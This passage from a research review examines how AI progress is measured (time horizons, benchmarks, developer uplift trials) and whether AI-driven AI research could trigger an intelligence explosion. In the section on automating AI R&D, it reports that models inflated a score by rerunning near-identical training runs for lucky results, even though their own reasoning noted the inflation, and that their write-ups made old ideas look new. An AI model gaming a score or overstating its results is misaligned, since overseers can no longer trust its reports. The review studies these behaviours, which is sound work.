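A single score also hides differences between models. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and Gemini models do better than predicted on a test that involves images. A developer that concentrated on the kinds of task most benchmarks cover could raise its score faster than its models improved in general.

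### Is progress accelerating?

The answer can depend on the vertical axis. In this invented series, somebody measures the best time horizon every six months:

| Month | Horizon (hours) | Hours gained | Doublings since the start | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 0 | |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 30 | 18 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 60 | 30 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

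The series curves upwards when plotted in hours, because each gain is larger than the last, but it flattens out when plotted in log-hours, where each doubling takes up the same distance. Someone could therefore truthfully describe the same five measurements as showing either accelerating or slowing progress in AI.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI settles such disputes. To compare the size of two improvements, we need an interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores and time horizons can show which of two models is better, but neither is an interval scale.

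*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives an example from METR's data. It uses 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's graph shows the two steps as equal.

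An AI that improved steadily would therefore seem to speed up while it passed through the easy stretch. The best models passed through it between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. This could explain part of the faster trend since 2023, but not the rapid growth since 2025, because above 30 minutes, difficulty again rises almost evenly with the logarithm of time.

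Lewis's objection also applies to the ECI. Equal steps on the index represent equal differences in capability only if scores follow the assumed S-shaped curve. A differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

Still, some claims of acceleration depend less on the choice of scale than others. A series that curves upwards in log-hours must also curve upwards in hours, so a shrinking doubling time is better evidence of acceleration than a steep graph in hours. Some questions don't need an interval scale at all. For example, the date when AI will first complete a particular project is the same whether we plot hours or log-hours.

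Human time has another drawback as a unit for measuring takeoff. If nobody has completed a task, METR has to guess how long it would take a person, and for work far beyond human ability there is no clear answer. An AI that did as well on very long tasks as on short ones would have no finite time horizon, even though its abilities were limited. The measure therefore becomes less meaningful at the start of takeoff, if takeoff means going far beyond human level.

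### What happens if compute grows more slowly?

A trend can continue only as long as whatever drives it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that compute and time horizons both grew exponentially over the same years, and work out how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons.

Their model has two parts. The horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, and algorithms improve through experiments, which use experimental compute E:

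Y = F(A × C)

rate of improvement of A ∝ A^(1−b) × E^k

F can be any smooth function. The constant k says how much more progress comes from more experiments, and b says how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If E grows at a constant rate, A eventually grows at k/b times that rate. If C and E also grow at the same rate as each other, then

growth rate of Y = s × (1 + k/b) × growth rate of compute

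where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. Since both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, s must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the recent pace for AI chips sold, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about a year under the formula, and a 3.6-month doubling time to about six months. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

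They tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. In both families, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes. The trend flattened somewhat at the high end. The researchers inferred most of these horizons from benchmark scores and don't consider the test decisive.

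The other part, in which algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, is an assumption. The data from 2019 to 2025 can't confirm it, because anything else that grew steadily in those years, such as the number of researchers, would fit as well. The assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion, as Whitfill and colleagues say, so their forecast isn't evidence that takeoff will be slow. It shows how much a slowdown in compute would matter if AI researchers could not make up for it.

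The formula does not easily explain the recent speed-up. Horizons are now doubling about twice as often as in the original trend, but total training compute has kept growing at about the same rate, so something else seems to have changed.

### Is the recent speed-up temporary?

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate to explain why horizons have grown unusually fast, since developers have increased the compute they use for it much faster than their total compute. On this view, developers were catching up on a neglected method, and growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget.

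The pattern across subjects supports this explanation. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark where models work without external tools. Developers have not focused on that setup. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

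Doubling times also differ between sets of software tasks. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. They suspect that the human completion times used for the easier SWE-bench problems are too short. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons varied greatly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update found models weaker on tasks that need judgement. A doubling time from software is therefore a poor estimate of how fast AI as a whole is improving.

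How long reinforcement learning compute can keep catching up with pretraining compute depends on the initial gap and how much faster it grows. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 27 times as much compute for pretraining as for reinforcement learning. If a developer started from that ratio, then increased reinforcement learning compute 15-fold a year and pretraining compute fivefold, the gap would close in three years.

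Progress has sped up, but more reinforcement learning has not produced the sudden leap that some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) says he had seen reasonable arguments that more reinforcement learning might raise time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He estimates that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

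The explanation is plausible, but it implies a slowdown only if nothing replaces the extra growth from reinforcement learning when it ends. Developers might find another method, or AI might speed up research, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests it already does at one company. November's doubling time of 3.6 months gives no clear sign of a return to the old pace. The recent rate seems a better starting point than the seven-month one for forecasting the next year, but assuming that either will hold for five years would be reckless.

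### How well have extrapolations done?

METR's older trends have now had time to succeed or fail. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Each of the doubling times that METR had published by January 2026 implies a different horizon one year after that:

| Doubling time | Horizon predicted for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 18 hours |
| 165 days | 25 hours |
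| 131 days | 37 hours |
| 89 days | 92 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours. The long-run trend was too slow and the steepest recent trend was much too fast, while the two trends since 2023 came fairly close. The comparison can't show which of those two is more accurate, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12, and the newer tasks may not be equivalent to the older ones. But it does support a modest use of such trends, since extending them by a year gave the right order of magnitude.

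Individual forecasts have missed in both directions. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend would have given somewhat less than 20. Only weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the reported figure had passed the central guess but was still well inside the range. Cotra had noted that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very noisy (the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), so a single new model near the top of a test was weak grounds for a large revision to a forecast.

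*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, at first predicted faster progress than occurred. It assumed that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete at a given success rate, would double in less time with each doubling. In the discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench was 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of that month. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still had an 80% horizon of only about an hour.

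Members of the group behind the scenario then lengthened their forecasts, but by late 2026 they thought they had overcorrected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the pace of research appeared to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They based the change on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, which time-horizon trends do not measure.

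## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but neither can do Epoch AI's own work to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and all six fell short of that standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the two best models of the time averaged 65% on such tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects.

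Gaps like this matter for takeoff because AI speeds up research only by doing research work, and a benchmark score is indirect evidence that it can do that work.

### Why a score can rise faster than usefulness

Benchmark designers need tasks that they can grade cheaply and consistently, usually with a program. They therefore leave out work whose quality is a matter of judgement or becomes clear only after months, such as choosing what to study. Checkable tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so models tend to improve fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Some developers also train for particular benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

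A benchmark task normally comes with everything needed to solve it. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants, or remember why a colleague rejected an idea last year. A model that improved only at following complete instructions would score higher on benchmarks without getting better at either.

Automated tests also check only what their designers thought of, so a program can pass them and still be too tangled to maintain. OpenAI found that tests taken from open-source projects can also be too strict. Programmers wrote them to check one specific change, so they may reject other valid solutions.

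Average scores hide unreliability. Suppose model A always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while model B has a 75% chance of success on every task. Both score 75%. Someone who knows which tasks model A can do can give it those tasks without checking the results, but has to check everything model B does.

The cost of checking can make a large rise in the score worthless. Suppose a job takes a person an hour. The person lets AI try first, checks the result and does the whole job by hand if the AI got it wrong. With a success rate of p, the average time in minutes is

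time = checking time + (1 − p) × 60

| AI's success rate | Average time if checking takes 15 minutes | Average time if checking takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 75% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 95% | 18 minutes | 48 minutes |

If a task takes an hour by hand and checking the AI's work takes 45 minutes, the AI saves no time until its success rate passes 75%. Usefulness can also catch up with benchmark scores suddenly, because a person who trusts the AI enough to stop checking saves nearly the whole hour.

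Benchmarks can miss some practical progress too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from software harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model use tools and work on files. A benchmark that runs every model in the same simple harness doesn't measure this improvement.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

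METR (March 2026) compared automated grading with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a real program. It used SWE-bench Verified, which counts an AI's fix to an open-source project as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

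Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, and others because the fix didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

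The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, so the result does not establish a limit on what the models can do. Models can also improve without much change in the acceptance rate. It barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many fixes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

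For takeoff, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing, because a constant proportional error would not change the growth rate. METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So although the study is strong evidence that the scores overstate usefulness, it is weak evidence that they overstate the pace of progress.

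### Timing developers with and without AI

Timing people at their normal work measures usefulness more directly. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who submitted 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

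This slowdown, which people still cite, was measured with tools from early 2025. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

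METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which are the jobs that would have shown a large effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

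A reanalysis of the data gives some idea of how much task selection matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates are modest, but they can't include the tasks that developers never submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models do speed developers up materially, without settling on a figure.

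In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that avoids some of these problems. METR gave all participants the same task and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

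This is good evidence that a newer model can help people more with research engineering. But nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show the total uplift. The task also had a single number to improve, which suits current models well. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their own work, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

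### Which parts of AI research can AI already do?

Models are strongest where progress is easy to measure. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Agents can also complete very large, well-specified projects. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler and the conversion of a huge game to a new platform, all of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than you would expect from the agents' time horizons.

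*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research tasks on which agents have beaten experts, including speeding up the training of a small language model and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. A program scores each attempt at these tasks, so the agent can try many variations and keep whatever works.

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when no such score exists. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model and separate GPU credits to answer each question. The original researchers then graded the papers it wrote as they would submissions to a top conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave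 one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. Their initial hypotheses were similar to the researchers' own, but they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

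The agents also used feedback badly. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later considered decisive, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the study. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness gave much the same result.

In a narrower test of invention for Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it. Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought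 no improvement.

Here a score was available, and both models raised theirs by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky results, although their reasoning indicated that this would inflate the scores. Their write-ups also made old ideas look new. A developer would therefore have to check all such work carefully, which takes up some of the time that AI saves. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence went against.

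Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain the shortfall. Agents can also fail at engineering, even on shorter jobs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

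METR's November tests included designing new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own research. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues did not compare AI with humans working under the same conditions. The unpublished papers came from months of work on their questions, and Epoch AI chose a human method that was already known to work. Most researchers would probably also fail to produce a strong paper in six days or a successful new training method on demand. So these results show that AI could not match good human research with the resources it had, but not how it compares with an ordinary researcher in the same position.

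It is also unclear how much this weakness would hold back AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined metrics. If most progress came from improving such metrics, AI could speed it up a great deal even if it still wrote poor conference papers.

### From a high score to replacing the worker

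METR's time-horizon graph supports the conclusion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers only if the tested tasks are a fair sample of those workers' jobs and AI can do the jobs' other tasks too, reliably enough that nobody has to supervise it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that many people draw this conclusion from the graph.

AI research shows how many tasks a job can include. Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Even if a model did the coding tasks perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which experiments are worth running. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.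 People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system.

Reliability is a further obstacle. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 12 minutes, whereas a benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours. But Udinmwen reports that the agents also complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If the risk of failure were constant per minute, an 80% success rate at 12 minutes would fall to 11% at two hours and 1% at four. Task length therefore probably isn't the main reason the agents fail.

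Some of the tasks may be vague or depend on information the agent doesn't have. Others may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 80% success at any length. Naam's comparison is good evidence that researchers can't hand over their work unchecked, but it is a poor measure of how long a task AI can manage.

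A high score does support the more modest conclusion that AI can take over more tasks like those in the test when someone specifies them and checks the results. That can speed up research considerably without replacing any researcher, so evidence that AI can't replace researchers doesn't count against a speedup.

### From a gap today to a lasting gap

The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will stay bad for years at whatever it does badly now. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents were another decade away from really working. Two months later, after trying some newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. 80,000 Hours describes this reversal in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* METR's finding of a 19% slowdown went out of date almost as quickly.

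Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before showing them any results. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one. Performance on tasks that need judgement is also improving. A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It now rates the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Owen and Bye also describe progress on research tasks as exceptionally fast, despite the poor results of their own test.

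Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied. The difference would matter if the tasks had stayed the same, but OpenAI says its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. If researchers assign harder ones as agents improve, the measured horizon can stay flat while the agents get better. Finding out how the gap is changing would require giving successive models the same real tasks and having people judge the results by the same standard.

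There is still a reason to expect judgement to improve more slowly than coding. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody can quickly calculate whether a research direction was a good choice. AI reviewers might supply that reward. If they can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train models in research judgement, and the gap might close quickly. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision, and the human experts agreed with it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Researchers could test whether AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones by giving them a mixture that experts had already graded.

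## When does AI that does AI research make progress accelerate?

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind the trends in loss, test scores and time horizons, and the number of researchers grew every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Anyone who extends a trend from those years assumes that research effort will keep growing at about the same rate.

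Whitfill and colleagues considered how this assumption could fail if compute grew more slowly. It could also fail in the other direction if AI took over the research. The amount of research would then depend on how good AI had already become, so improvements in AI could speed up further improvements. Past data would show little sign of this, because the feedback was weak while people did most of the research.

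### The premise missing from Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for such feedback in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

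Good's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than 22% better than the first. His argument also needs the premise that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

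History gives some reason to doubt that premise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries came first. The same may be true of AI. Whether AI research would accelerate therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, compared with how quickly the AI workforce grows.

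### How research effort turns into progress

Most models of this process adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the technology's current level. In AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half the training compute to reach a given level of capability. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

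The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes the same researchers twice as long as the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows at any β above zero.

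Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons used an equation of the same form, with experimental compute as the only kind of effort. As in that forecast, if effort grows at a constant rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

This is the return to research. If r is 1.2, each doubling of research effort eventually brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

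A past trend in efficiency is not enough to predict how AI researchers would affect the pace of progress, because the same trend gives different values of r in the formula depending on how fast research effort grew. Suppose efficiency has doubled every three months for years. If research effort doubled every 3.6 months over the same period, r is 1.2. If effort also doubled every three months, r is 1, and if it doubled every 2.1 months, r is 0.7.

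### What changes when AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Holding chips fixed is reasonable because new ones take years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

Better algorithms can strengthen the AI workforce in two ways, according to Chan and colleagues. They may reduce the compute needed to run finished models, so that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Or they may make training more efficient, so that the same compute produces more capable AI researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that this gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, though they call the assumption potentially questionable.

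In both cases I rises in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1. A doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, and the doubled workforce can go on to produce r further doublings. If r is above 1, each doubling brings the next one sooner. At exactly 1, doublings arrive at regular intervals. Below 1, they take longer and longer, even though AI is doing all the work and improving all the time.

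For a worked example, suppose that AI researchers never duplicate one another's efforts (λ is 1) and that the first doubling takes three months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 19 months |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 months |
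| 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 43 | 160 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. Based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling would add about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Ten doublings would then add about 45 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. After six months, efficiency has risen 4.4-fold if r is 1.2, fourfold if r is 1 and 3.4-fold if r is 0.7. Real estimates of efficiency differ from each other by more than these figures do. After two years, the increases are about 240,000-fold, 256-fold and 22-fold. Anyone who waits to see an acceleration in the efficiency curve itself could lose much of the time available to respond.

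### How fast has algorithmic efficiency grown?

The example assumes the first doubling takes three months, but the true starting pace is uncertain. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, and their estimates depend on which models they compare and which improvements they count.

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that efficiency in pretraining grew threefold a year. In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the growth at tenfold a year when improvements throughout the development process count too. Parker Whitfill and others had made a similarly broad estimate in 2025 and arrived at 3.5-fold. Hans Gundlach and others found that progress in pretraining depends on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues collect all these figures, which convert into the following doubling times:

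| What the estimate covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small training runs | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Pretraining, frontier training runs | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Whole development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Whole development process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The spread matters because, in the model, the time each later doubling takes is proportional to the time the first takes. At an r of 1.2, ten doublings take 19 months if the first takes three months, but 48 months if the first takes 7.6. Two people who agree about r could therefore still disagree by more than two years about how long takeoff would last.

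The higher figure is newer and covers more of what developers do, so it may be more relevant to AI research. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are uncertain, and any error in them also affects the efficiency estimates. The difference between small and large training runs is also a problem for this model, because it suggests that some improvements in algorithms helped only because compute was growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

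### How large is r?

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take the 2024 figure of threefold a year for efficiency and assume that effort, counting both people and compute, also grew about threefold. This gives an r of 1, the boundary between progress that accelerates and progress that slows down. With the same growth in effort, the 2026 figure of tenfold would give 2.1, and the 2.5-fold figure for frontier pretraining would give 0.83. Whether this method predicts acceleration or a slowdown therefore depends on which published estimate of efficiency is used.

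Chan and colleagues note that if only labour grows while the chips stay fixed, the relevant r is lower than an r that counts both labour and compute as research effort.

Erdil and colleagues used more careful statistical methods on several kinds of software. For chess programs they estimated r at about 0.83. For the other fields they gave 90% intervals:

| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
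| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The others are so wide that we can infer little about speed from them. In the worked example, ten doublings take under eight months at the upper end of the reinforcement learning interval and about 700 years at the lower end.

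*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is somewhat more favourable to acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. But two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions in the debate as "shakier than most people realize".

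The papers are also not all independent of one another. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI automates the work. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, by Erdil's co-author Tamay Besiroglu and others. An error in those estimates would therefore affect both later papers.

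Much of the difficulty in estimating r comes from measuring research effort. In computer chess, effort could mean the people who work on the strongest programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the smaller group often grows much faster, which makes r look lower. Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who had published in each area, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring areas. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort fitted the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. That assumption is implausible, so the data are too weak to show how much effort matters.

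Chan and colleagues list several possible biases in estimates of r. Compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, and researchers may have received credit for progress that more compute made possible, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, including better tools for AI agents, and that would make r too low. The models may also give too little weight to capability, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might never have an idea that occurs to one genius.

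The equation itself may fail when progress is this fast. Economists have tested it on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, whereas efficiency in the worked example grows 16-fold in the first year even without acceleration. On balance, the central estimates for AI suggest that r is somewhat above 1, which justifies taking acceleration seriously but not predicting it with confidence.

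### How long would takeoff last if the condition holds?

Chan and colleagues calculate how long it would take, after full automation, for research to reach ten times its present pace. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

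The λ of 1.40 is a weak point in this calculation. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their combined output, when duplicated work should make the gain smaller than that. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and about three years if λ is 0.6. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the length of takeoff also depends on how well large numbers of AI researchers can work in parallel.

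The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from automation, which could be large. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens a day, and current models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day. Chan and colleagues infer that one company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Even if they duplicated much of each other's work, so many additional researchers could make progress much faster from the outset, unless a shortage of some other input held them back.

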